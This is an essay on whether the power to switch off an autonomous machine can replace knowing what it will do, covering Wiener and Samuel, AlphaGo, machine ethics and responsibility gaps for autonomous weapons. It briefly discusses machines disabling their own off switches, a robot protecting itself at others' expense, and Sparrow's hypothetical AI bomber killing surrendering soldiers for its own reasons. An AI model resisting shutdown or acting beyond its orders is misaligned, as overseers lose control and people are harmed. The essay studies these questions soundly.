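# Moral predictability and responsibility for autonomous machines: can the power to switch a machine off replace knowing what it will do?

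## Predicting a machine, answering for it and stopping it

An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a program that plays checkers and an insulin pump that sets a diabetic patient's dose using blood sugar readings from a sensor. Either may surprise its makers. The checkers program may make a move they had not thought of, which at worst loses the game, while the pump may deliver enough insulin to put the patient in a coma.

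Makers and users of autonomous machines often cannot predict what the machines will do next, because the situations vary more than any designer can list or because a machine has learned part of its behaviour from data. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about when being unable to predict a machine is a moral problem, and about who is responsible if it does harm. They also disagree about whether anyone needs to predict what a machine will do if someone can switch it off.

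### Two kinds of unpredictability

People who call a machine "unpredictable" may mean that they do not know which action it will take or what the consequences will be, which is epistemic uncertainty. Or they may mean that they do not know whether its actions will be morally acceptable, which is moral unpredictability.

Two sets help distinguish epistemic uncertainty from moral unpredictability. Let *A* be the set of things the machine might do next, including their consequences, as far as its makers can tell. Let *M* be the set of things it would be morally acceptable for the machine to do. The makers face epistemic uncertainty whenever *A* has more than one member. They face moral unpredictability whenever they cannot tell whether the member of *A* that occurs will also be in *M*.

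For the checkers program, *A* may be large, but every member of it is a legal move on a board, and all of them lie in *M*. The program's play therefore involves plenty of epistemic uncertainty but no moral unpredictability. That verdict may change if someone has bet his house on the game, because the moves then have different consequences.

In the less familiar opposite case, people know what the machine will do but not whether it is acceptable. A hospital program might assign the last free ventilator by a fixed, public rule that gives it to the patient with the most expected years of life. Anyone with the patients' records can work out the result beforehand, and everyone knows what will happen to the patient who goes without, so *A* has a single member. Yet thoughtful people disagree about whether such a rule is fair to the old and the disabled, and the hospital may not know whether its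 machine acts acceptably. This doubt is about the boundary of *M*, so testing the software would not remove it.

The pump's makers cannot forecast every dose, and some possible doses are dangerous. But they can set a maximum, which shrinks *A* without telling them which dose comes next. If every remaining dose falls inside *M*, the moral problem is solved even though the makers still can't predict the dose. The fit is rarely perfect, since a dose that is harmless after a meal may be dangerous to the same patient when she has skipped one. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates another drawback of limits with a personalised healthcare system whose designers cap the exercise it can recommend. The cap blocks some harmful advice, but it may also block advice that would have been safer or more effective than anything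 the designers foresaw.

Predictability alone does not make a machine good. There is no doubt of either kind about a machine that is certain to injure everyone who touches it.

### Conditions and kinds of responsibility

Whether anyone deserves blame for a surprise is a separate question. Porter and colleagues go back to Aristotle, who held that people deserve praise or blame only for voluntary actions, meaning those that originate in the person and are done knowingly. Modern accounts commonly keep both requirements. The person must have had power over the act (the control condition) and must have known, or could fairly have been expected to know, what it would bring about (the knowledge condition).

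Without that last clause, careless people could use their ignorance as an excuse. Ignorance excuses someone only if reasonable diligence would not have prevented it. An engineer who skips the tests does not know that the pump overdoses patients, but she is at fault for not knowing. Porter and colleagues add that if engineers could in principle understand a system's behaviour, the person whose job is to analyse it has a duty to understand it.

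Machines that learn make this kind of ignorance more common. Regulators of cars and aircraft traditionally approve a whole type after examining the first machine, because they assume the rest will behave the same way. But if a machine keeps learning in use, two copies that start out identical may come to behave differently, and engineers may be unable to tell whether an error lies in the design or in what one copy has learned. If a copy then does harm that no one could have foreseen, however diligent, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should answer for the harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

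In the 1960s Peter Strawson based moral responsibility on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, rather than on conditions of this sort. People respond with these attitudes to the good or ill will they see in one another. On his view, we would ask whether the pump's makers showed the regard that patients can reasonably expect. The makers' knowledge would still matter as evidence of how much they cared.

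The word "responsible" also has several senses, and when a machine causes harm, a person may be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose a pump overdoses a patient because of an error in its software. The programmer who wrote the faulty line is causally responsible, since the overdose would not have happened without it. So is the nurse who fitted the pump. But the nurse had no reason to suspect a fault and so is not to blame, and the programmer is to blame only if she knew of the error or should have found it. The head of the company may also be blameless, yet still owe the family an explanation of what the company tested, what it knew and why it sold the pump. This duty to explain is close to the word's Latin root, *respondeo*, "to answer".

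Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it may hold without moral blame. Porter and colleagues note that criminal law tends to spare a defendant who lacks moral fault, whereas civil law can make a person pay without it. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, explain that legal responsibility can differ from moral responsibility because it often serves to deter harm beforehand and to compensate victims afterwards. A court can do both by making a manufacturer who did nothing wrong pay the family, but this doesn't settle who was to blame.

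So far, responsibility has meant answering for a past harm. It can also be forward-looking, as a duty to maintain some state of affairs, such as safety. A person in charge of an off switch plausibly has such a duty. She may have no idea what the machine will do next, but she can stop it from doing anything after that, so the switch seems to give her the control that the control condition requires. If she sees the danger and does nothing, she is partly responsible for the harm. However, she has to see the danger first, and the switch does not help her do that.

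### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The British mathematician Alan Turing brought the power switch into the discussion almost as an aside, in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year. He was considering what would follow if machines came to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, he said, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species "feel greatly humbled". The sentence is about human pride, and Turing took no position in it on whether the switch would work. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper about a robot that can disable its own switch, quotes the sentence and examines how difficult Turing's idea would be to carry out.

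By 1960 the question had become more practical. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), wanted to correct what he saw as public complacency. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he disputed the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore intervene at any time to change its course.

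Wiener's main example was a checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to features of the position, such as the number of pieces or their mobility, based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines are not under the "completely effective control" of their makers, who no longer understand many of the steps by which the machines reach their results.

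Wiener then turned from prediction to stopping the machine, and made two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it was doing, when criticism is useless, just as a driver may see a wall too late to avoid hitting it. The second is that human action depends on feedback, and a person with the power to intervene may lack the information he needs to know that he should. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Wiener therefore warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

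That warning also applies to slow machines, as Wiener's own example of a bottle factory shows. The owner sets the factory to produce as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. He could have stopped the line at any time in those six months, since the machinery was slow enough and the switch presumably worked, but he didn't know that he needed to.

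For Wiener, therefore, the less people can stop a machine, the more they must know about it before they start it. Where a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene in time, he wrote, its users "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had in mind a learning machine that trains on war games and then decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. If the games are scored wrongly, the machine may achieve what the scoring counts as a victory even though the country is destroyed. Wiener had better evidence that a machine can exceed its maker's understanding than that this is dangerous. The checkers program did exceed its maker's understanding, but it could do nothing worse than win at checkers. For the danger, he relied on fables, analogies and a hypothetical war.

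Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and reaffirms the maxim Wiener had rejected: apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

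Samuel's claim is odd given his own checkers program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes giving the program a list of features whose correct signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified", along with a method for finding the weights. Still, Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's is about whether anyone can foresee that behaviour or catch it in time. Both can be right, because a program's behaviour may follow from its instructions at every step and still take its programmer completely by surprise.

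Samuel's passage is about intentions and doesn't mention an off switch. One can infer from it that a machine without a will has no wish of its own to keep running. That would be some reassurance against a rebellion, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a rebellion, because his bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. Tracing a machine's intentions to the programmer also doesn't settle whether the programmer deserves blame, because the knowledge condition must still be met.

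Two decades later, Samuel thought that events had shown Wiener to be mostly wrong. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears "largely unjustified". The events of those twenty years are fair evidence about the machines of that period, but they are not evidence against Wiener's conditional claim that if a machine acts faster than people can learn what it is doing, the power to turn it off will not save them.

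### The argument from the switch

People who rely on a switch seldom spell out their reasoning. It can be put like this:

1. Not knowing what a machine will do is a moral problem only because the machine may do intolerable harm.
2. Someone who can switch a machine off can keep it from doing intolerable harm.
3. Someone can switch this machine off.
4. Therefore, not knowing what this machine will do is not a moral problem.

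The conclusion follows from the premises. One might dispute the first premise, because a machine can wrong people without harming them much, for example by treating them unfairly, and a patient whose pump stopped just in time may still want to know why it went wrong. The third is often true in the trivial sense that the machine has an off button. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is true of some machines and false of others.

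To see what would make it true, take a stop to be any human or automatic act that halts, disables or withdraws a machine, and follow one through. A danger arises at time *t*₀. Someone notices at *t*₁ and gives the command at *t*₂, and the machine stops at *t*₃. The total harm is whatever the machine does between *t*₀ and *t*₃, plus whatever comes of its standing idle afterwards. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in each second of that interval. For the total to stay tolerable, five things must hold:

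1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. Someone able and entitled to act does so.
3. The command works.
4. The stopped state is no worse than running.
5. The harm already done is tolerable.

These five conditions for a useful stop are reconstructed from the second premise. No author cited above lists them in this form, though most of the first and part of the fifth come from Wiener's article. The premise fails if any one of the conditions is not met.

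An automatic device may do the noticing and the acting if someone with the authority to do so has installed it. Ability and entitlement are separate requirements, since a bystander may be next to the button without the right to press it while the official who has that right is asleep. The third condition covers cut wires and lost radio links as well as machines that can disable their own switches. People most easily forget the fourth, because switching off most household appliances is harmless, unlike switching off an aircraft engine in flight. Engineers use "safe state" to mean a condition in which a stopped machine does no further harm, by acting or by failing to act, and some machines have no such state.

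The first and fifth conditions require some of the knowledge that the switch was supposed to make unnecessary. The person watching can notice a danger only if she knows what one looks like. She also needs an upper limit on what the machine can do between *t*₀ and *t*₃ to be confident beforehand that the harm will be tolerable. That limit is a prediction, though a much weaker one than a forecast of the machine's next action, and deciding what harm is tolerable is a moral judgement.

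## AlphaGo: unpredictable moves without moral risk

AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, is a famous successor to the checkers program that beat its own programmer. In March 2016 it played a match against the champion Lee Sedol, and its move 37 in the second game became a standard example of a machine doing something its makers had not foreseen.

Nobody at Google had written a rule that called for the move. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings that training adjusts. Alaieri and Vellino report in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that the networks learned from many human games, and that AlphaGo used them to narrow down the moves worth considering and to evaluate positions. Samuel had at least chosen the features that his checkers program weighed, whereas AlphaGo's developers chose a training method, and the resulting settings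 do not amount to reasons a person can follow. Even after the match, according to Alaieri and Vellino, the developers found it difficult to know why the program had made its mistakes or its brilliant moves.

A program that plays better than its makers is bound to surprise them. Anyone who could predict each of AlphaGo's moves without running the program could play Go as well as it does.

### The complexity argument

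Some philosophers and engineers treat this kind of unpredictability as a reason to build artificial moral agents, machines that make moral judgements and act on them. According to this complexity argument, as robots become more complex, engineers can no longer tell what the robots will do in new situations. Engineers cannot program the right response to a situation they cannot foresee, so the robot needs moral competence of its own to handle it.

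van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject it. They point out that it takes for granted that people ought to put complex robots in places where a surprise could hurt someone. AlphaGo's designers may have no idea which move comes next, but this is no moral problem, because the program does nothing except play Go. Designers who cannot predict a machine should therefore restrict the context in which it works, and they do not need to teach it ethics.

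Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see this as ordinary engineering. Manufacturers put guards on lawn mowers and sensors in lift doors, and people do not use chainsaws in daycare centres. Designers can also restrict a machine's role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, works on matters of life and death, but it only estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack, and the human operator decides what to do.

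Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer the objection that people are unpredictable too, yet we trust them with moral decisions. They argue that society restricts dangerous people by imprisoning them, and that although we may not know what a stranger will do next, most of us assume he won't harm us on purpose.

Restricting the context keeps *A*, the things the machine might do, inside *M*, the acceptable ones, as the maximum dose does for an insulin pump. It does not make the machine any easier to predict. AlphaGo can still play any of hundreds of legal moves at the start of a game. Where the restriction succeeds completely, as it does on a Go board, there is no danger to notice, so nobody needs an off switch either.

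### Replies from machine ethicists

Eight researchers and commentators, writing alone or in pairs, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They disagree about the complexity argument, and some reject it too.

Alejandro Rosas agrees that AlphaGo can be unpredictable and still need no ethics, but he concludes that the problem of complexity depends on how many kinds of facts a machine can learn and how freely it can act on them, not just on whether it is unpredictable. AlphaGo's knowledge is limited to Go. A cash machine deals only with accounts and payments, so its designers can make it pay out the right sum without giving it any principle of honesty. But a robot that moved freely through the world and could learn facts of every kind would also learn what harms people and what harms itself.

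Rosas thinks it unwise to build such a robot without teaching it that harm is bad. He expects that a robot blocked from learning moral rules would protect itself regardless of the harm to others. Its designers could instead remove all its ability to act, but he doubts that this is feasible and thinks trying might be more dangerous than letting the robot reason about morality. He would rather guide its moral learning, as parents guide a child's, and perhaps hard-wire some constraints against selfish behaviour.

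Rosas goes too far in claiming that unpredictability becomes morally risky only in machines with such broad knowledge. An insulin pump has little information about a patient beyond her blood sugar, and a surprising dose may still kill her. His prediction about the amoral robot also assumes that it would care about its own survival. He is more convincing on why general machines are hard to restrict. To keep a machine's actions inside *M*, a designer needs some idea of the ways it could do harm, and there are more of these ways the more the machine can learn and do.

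Erica Neely understands the wish to sidestep the problem of complexity through that restriction, but doubts that designers can do so in the long run. Unlike AlphaGo, a truly autonomous machine would meet a range of situations and need the flexibility to respond to them. Ben Byford, another contributor, expects commercial pressure to put AlphaGo's successors to work well beyond Go, "to satisfy shareholders and human intrigue alike". These are forecasts about what people will do, and they don't show that restriction fails where people keep to it.

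Neely's other objection is that van Wynsberghe and Robbins hold machines to a double standard. Society locks up only people who have broken its rules, even though others might break them too. She asks why we should assume that a random machine would intentionally hurt us if we may assume that a random person would not.

Part of the answer is that we have long experience of people and little of any new machine. Society also restricts some people before they have done anything wrong. It forbids untrained people to perform surgery, however kind they are, because good intentions don't prevent bad operations. Likewise, a presumption of innocence about intentions would not make the pump that delivers too much insulin any safer, because the pump has no intentions.

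Alan Winfield's reply may weaken both sides' arguments more than any other. He writes that all robots behave more or less unpredictably in the real world because the world itself is unpredictable, especially with people in it. Complexity is therefore no special reason to build artificial moral agents. If they ever became practical, he would want them tested more strictly and overseen more closely than other robots. But his premise also limits what designers can achieve by restricting a machine. Even a simple robot with a fixed program may do something unexpected when a child runs in front of it. AlphaGo avoids this problem because it acts only on a Go board, where even an opponent's strangest reply is a legal move.

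Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson think the right kind of machine could handle new situations well. In their systems, an ethical principle drives all the machine's behaviour. The machine learns the principle from clear cases, where ethicists agree on what matters and what to do, and can then apply it to cases nobody foresaw. The Andersons say they have observed this in their own projects. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, describes one of these projects, EthEl, a program that deals with patients who refuse their medicine. It weighs the harm of a missed dose against respect for the patient's choice. Because the Andersons can state the principle, people can inspect it and cite it to justify what the machine did. They add that humans have a poor record by comparison, since some behave unethically all the time.

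If this works, the makers have moral predictability without epistemic certainty. But the Andersons say only that the principle can "ideally" ensure ethical behaviour. A new situation may have a morally important feature that none of the training cases had, and a machine that misjudges the facts will apply even a perfect principle wrongly. Consistency wouldn't prevent such mistakes and would make the machine repeat them.

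The Andersons are right to insist on a principle that people can read. Alaieri and Vellino consider training a machine in ethics the way AlphaGo was trained in Go, from many examples, and they note that such a machine might be just as hard to explain. It might choose the best action in a complicated case and be wrongly condemned because people could not follow its calculation. The result of a Go game gives some evidence of whether a strange move was good, but moral decisions have no agreed final score. Without an explanation, nobody could tell whether a strange moral decision was a good one, like move 37, or a mistake.

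Designers can also combine restriction with moral reasoning. Adam Poulsen would let machines make ethical decisions only in a limited set of situations that designers choose beforehand, with safety always taking priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, out of respect for her independence, but takes control back when she is about to hit something. Fabio Fossa considers a cruder safeguard, a machine that freezes whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation. He objects that such a machine would no longer work autonomously and would lose much of its appeal. The safeguard would also work only if the machine could recognise moral situations and if standing still were harmless.

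### Enclosing the machine's surroundings

Most useful machines don't operate within limits as narrow as a Go board, but people can sometimes build such limits around them. Robbins later developed this idea as "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan describe. A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone with its arm, as a humanoid robot working at the sink might. For Robbins, people have enveloped an AI system when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. This doesn't require them to know which output will come next.

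Formosa and Ryan object that the drawbacks of enclosure are often too great. They argue that nobody can put barricades around care robots or companion robots, and their main counterexample is the driverless car. If driverless cars were confined to fenced-off roads, travellers elsewhere would be left with more dangerous human drivers, and the cars could still meet an animal that had broken through the fence. Enclosure may therefore make a machine less useful without preventing surprises.

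The strength of this objection depends on the machine. A dishwasher loses almost nothing by working in a box, since it only needs to reach the plates, but a robot that helps frail people out of bed has to be where they are. An imperfect enclosure may still be worth having, because a fence that stops most animals prevents most collisions with them. The surprises that get through matter most if the designers treated the enclosure as perfect and provided no other safeguard.

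Some moral problems remain even in a perfect enclosure. Formosa and Ryan list three kinds of cases in which they think safety alone is not enough: when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when the machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. They argue that in these cases the machine should make the moral judgement if handing it to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. The hospital program that assigns the last ventilator has to weigh one patient's safety against another's, but the hospital usually has time to ask a doctor, so this example gives little support to building an artificial moral agent.

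### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on the difference between AlphaGo and a dangerous machine. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a set of possible outcomes with probabilities *p* is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain carries none.

If a Go program has 250 legal moves partway through a game and its makers consider them all equally likely, the entropy of its next move is log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. Every legal move is morally acceptable, so the makers are certain that the next move will be acceptable even though they are very uncertain which move it will be. The probability of an acceptable move is 1, and the entropy of its acceptability is zero.

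A hypothetical medical device works properly in 99% of uses and kills the patient in the other 1%. Its entropy is 0.01 × log₂ 100 + 0.99 × log₂ (1/0.99), or about 0.08 bits. By this measure, the device's next action is roughly a hundredth as uncertain as the Go program's next move. Yet nobody should use it on a healthy person. After 100 uses, the chance that it has killed at least once is about 63%.

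To judge a machine's danger, the makers need to know how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Entropy measures only how unsure they are about the outcome. Measuring it over acceptability instead of over actions would rank the two machines correctly, with zero bits for the Go program and 0.08 for the device. But a device that kills 99% of the time also has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that always kills has an entropy of zero.

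Weapons are a less artificial example of the same point. Formosa and Ryan, drawing on work by Roff and Danks, compare a plain bomb with an autonomous weapon that has ethical constraints built in. The bomb will explode unless it malfunctions. The autonomous weapon is harder to predict, because it might hold its fire if it detects a child. If trust means relying on something to behave as expected, as people trust a car to start in the morning, they may therefore trust the autonomous weapon less. But people can also trust someone because they understand why she acts as she does, and in this sense they might trust the autonomous weapon more.

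A weapon that holds fire when it detects a child can be less predictable than a plain bomb and, other things being equal, more acceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a child is near the target in 10 of every 100 strikes, and that the weapon detects the child in 8 of those 10 and never holds fire by mistake. The plain bomb explodes every time, with zero bits of uncertainty, and 10 of the explosions are near a child. The other weapon holds fire in 8% of strikes, which gives about 0.4 bits of uncertainty, and explodes near a child only twice.

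Other things may not be equal. The detector may do worse in smoke or at night than in tests. Commanders who rely on it may fire into places where they would never have dropped a plain bomb, so more children might die. The example shows only that a less predictable weapon can be the better one, not that this weapon is good enough to use.

### Predicting the fleet but not the single case

A designer who cannot say whether a device will kill its next user may still know roughly how many users it will kill. If people use the device with the 1% fault 10,000 times, and each use is independent, the expected number of deaths is 100, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130.

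Thoma (2022) shows in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this changes which choices seem reasonable. In her example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second accident would save more lives on average, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

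Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way, and their outcomes are independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Refusing the gamble now looks unreasonably cautious, so a designer who sets the policy for every centre can hardly defend the certain rescue, although a coordinator who faces the choice once in her career can.

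Engineers often program machines to maximise the expected value of some goal, which means accepting such gambles. Thoma argues that this suits a machine acting for its designers or for regulators. It may not suit one acting for an individual user, who has only her own case to consider and may reasonably want to avoid the worst outcome. This also makes it harder for designers and users to share responsibility, since a choice may be justifiable from the designer's position but not from the user's.

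Foreseeing the rate also matters for the knowledge condition. Not knowing which patients would die does not excuse the maker of the device with the 1% fault, because she knew that about one in a hundred would. She needs a justification for selling it, and she might have one if the device cured a disease that otherwise killed half its victims.

All these figures assume that the uses are independent. Copies of a machine often run the same software, so a fault that appears in one copy may appear in all of them on the same day. The 10,000 uses are then closer to one large gamble than to 10,000 small ones, and the total is no longer predictable. The rate comes from past use or tests, and it may change when the machine is used somewhere new or continues to learn.

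### What undecidability shows

Some limits on prediction are mathematical. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes an engineer with a criminal past who has written the software for a railway switch. The software may be sound, or it may contain hidden instructions to send a trolley into a group of workers. A robot guard has the complete code and unlimited time to examine it. It must release the engineer if the code is harmless and detain her if it is not. The code fully determines which choice is right, yet no algorithm can choose correctly for every program the engineer might have written.

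The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. If a program *P* could always determine this correctly, someone could write a program *Q* that takes the text of any program and uses *P* to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. *Q* runs forever if *P* predicts that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When *Q* is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if *P* predicts that it will finish, and finishes if *P* predicts that it will run forever. *P* is wrong in both cases, so no such *P* can exist.

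Englert and colleagues extend the result to programs that always finish quickly. For any program *B* with a fixed input, one can write a control program that, given an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of *B* and throws the switch towards the workers if *B* finishes within those steps. Each run is short, but some input will trigger the harmful instruction if and only if *B* eventually finishes, so a method that could always detect the danger would also solve the halting problem.

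This shows that no general method can correctly answer, for every program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing, but it doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than the robot. Designers also don't have to deal with every possible program, because they can write one that they can prove is safe. Nobody could foresee AlphaGo's moves, but a few lines of code that reject every illegal move guarantee that it never makes one.

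Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply proofs, in a form a computer can check, that the software meets its specification. Such a proof doesn't show that the specification is morally adequate or that the hardware will work. But it undercuts the excuse that Englert and colleagues most fear hearing from a government whose autonomous weapon commits a war crime, that the crime was a mathematically unavoidable exception. The theorem doesn't make any particular crime unavoidable, and nobody forced the government to use a weapon whose software it could not check.

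### What developers did about it in 2019

Some developers had already restricted their systems. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies working on AI, in fields including healthcare, vehicles and industrial processes. All six worried that their systems might act unpredictably. A developer of medical software had cut functions and narrowed the use of machine learning, which left the team with fewer results it could not explain. Another respondent used the system only in confined spaces. Others tested their models, chose more representative training data or decided in advance which errors they could accept. None of the measures they listed gave the machine moral judgement of its own.

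Plans for what to do after a surprise were often less detailed. The vehicle company had backup systems, but two respondents at a large software company spoke of being willing to react and of apologising. All the respondents told Vakkuri and colleagues that their development practices did not take ethics into account, although they all considered ethics useful.

Six interviews can't show how common any of this was, even in 2019, or what companies do today. The developers tried to prevent harm but placed the main responsibility for dealing with a machine's errors on the users, such as doctors, who were supposed to judge the system's output critically. Awkwardly, the developers also thought that users had little to gain from seeing how the system worked.

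## Sparrow's bomber: who is responsible when nobody foresaw the act

AlphaGo's makers did not have to answer for its strange moves, because the worst it could do was lose a game. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined a machine whose unexpected acts kill people. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has neither misidentified them nor misread its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that a massacre would frighten other troops, but none of its reasons could justify the act. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft has no pilot.

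Sparrow holds that armies may not use such weapons if nobody is responsible for the deaths they cause. An army that kills people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A practical reason is that the threat of prosecution cannot deter war crimes for which nobody can be prosecuted. Sparrow accepts that freak accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons whose killings typically leave no one responsible.

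Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, argues that widely accepted weapons don't express it either. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't seem to express much respect for the person the shell lands on. But an officer chose to fire the shell and can answer for it, so the reply does not address Sparrow's earlier demand that someone be responsible.

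### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow holds the programmer responsible for this unintended act if she was negligent. But if she warned the air force that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly for Sparrow, an aircraft that learns from experience may make choices that the programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming her for those choices would be like blaming a parent for what her children do after they have left her care.

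The commander launched the aircraft knowing that it might go wrong. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place, and Sparrow grants that this comparison might be close enough if the aircraft were merely unpredictable. But armies want such aircraft because they can choose their own targets, and he thinks that if the aircraft really makes the choice, the commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. Punishing her for the aircraft's decisions therefore becomes less fair as the aircraft becomes more independent.

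The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers. Its suffering would have to matter enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if we later found it was innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so its death would be as bad as a human soldier's, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to war in the soldier's place. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard.

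Child soldiers are in a similar position. They are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but they don't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. An army that uses such weapons must then either punish no one for the killings, which wrongs the victims, or punish an officer for something she could not control.

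Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the commander. Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder even though the assassin acts freely, and the assassin's guilt does not reduce the client's. Sparrow could answer that the client wanted the victim dead, while the commander did not want a massacre. That is true, so any case against the commander has to rest on the risk she took.

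### How learning reduces control

Sparrow's excuse for the programmer resembles an argument that Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel, had published in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias begins with ordinary products. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user learns what the product will do from the operating manual, or from common knowledge in the candle's case, and so takes over control of it from the maker.

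Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. If one floor hosts a conference for a week, the lifts learn to wait there, and afterwards they have to unlearn it. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

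He describes programmers losing control in stages. A programmer who writes code line by line can inspect and correct every line. If she trains a neural network instead, she can only test its behaviour from outside, and if the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution of many candidate programs produces the software, so she has not written it herself.

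Knowing that 97% of lifts work almost optimally helps show whether selling them was reasonable, though it would not make the manufacturer responsible for this one wait. Matthias is too quick to dismiss the statistic on the grounds that it cannot guarantee against a particular error. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. Most office workers would probably accept a small risk of a long wait if it made their usual waits shorter, but the soldiers in Sparrow's column did not agree to any such trade-off.

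Matthias's responsibility gap requires only a machine that nobody can adequately predict or control. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that Sparrow's gap is more specific. It arises only when a machine acts for its own reasons and is competent enough to excuse the people in charge but not to take the blame itself. Sparrow himself treated the autonomous weapons of 2007 as comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias thinks that society will not give up learning machines, so its moral practice and laws must change, whereas Sparrow would keep the moral rule and give up the weapons.

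### Accepting a known risk

An obvious reply to both is that whoever uses an unpredictable machine knows it is unpredictable and could have decided not to use it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to Sparrow's commander. She meets the control condition because she could choose whether to activate the weapon. She also meets the knowledge condition because she could foresee that it might make errors once it was acting by itself, so she can be blamed.

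Whether she is responsible depends on how much she could foresee. If the aircraft had attacked surrendering troops in 1 of every 200 test encounters, she could not plead ignorance, just as the maker of the medical device with the known 1% fault could not. If thorough tests and years of service had produced no attack of this kind, she would still know that the aircraft might make some error, but that is true of every machine and every subordinate. If such knowledge were enough for blame, the owner of a well-maintained boiler would be to blame when it exploded.

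Even if the commander was reckless, she is to blame for taking a risk, which is different from ordering a massacre. She would have been just as reckless if the aircraft had flown home without hurting anyone.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) report that the usual response to the argument from known risk is that refusing to use any unpredictable machine would sacrifice machines that are useful and increasingly safe on average. If autonomous aircraft wrongly killed far fewer people than human pilots do, launching them might be justified, and perhaps nobody would then be to blame for the wrongful killings that remained.

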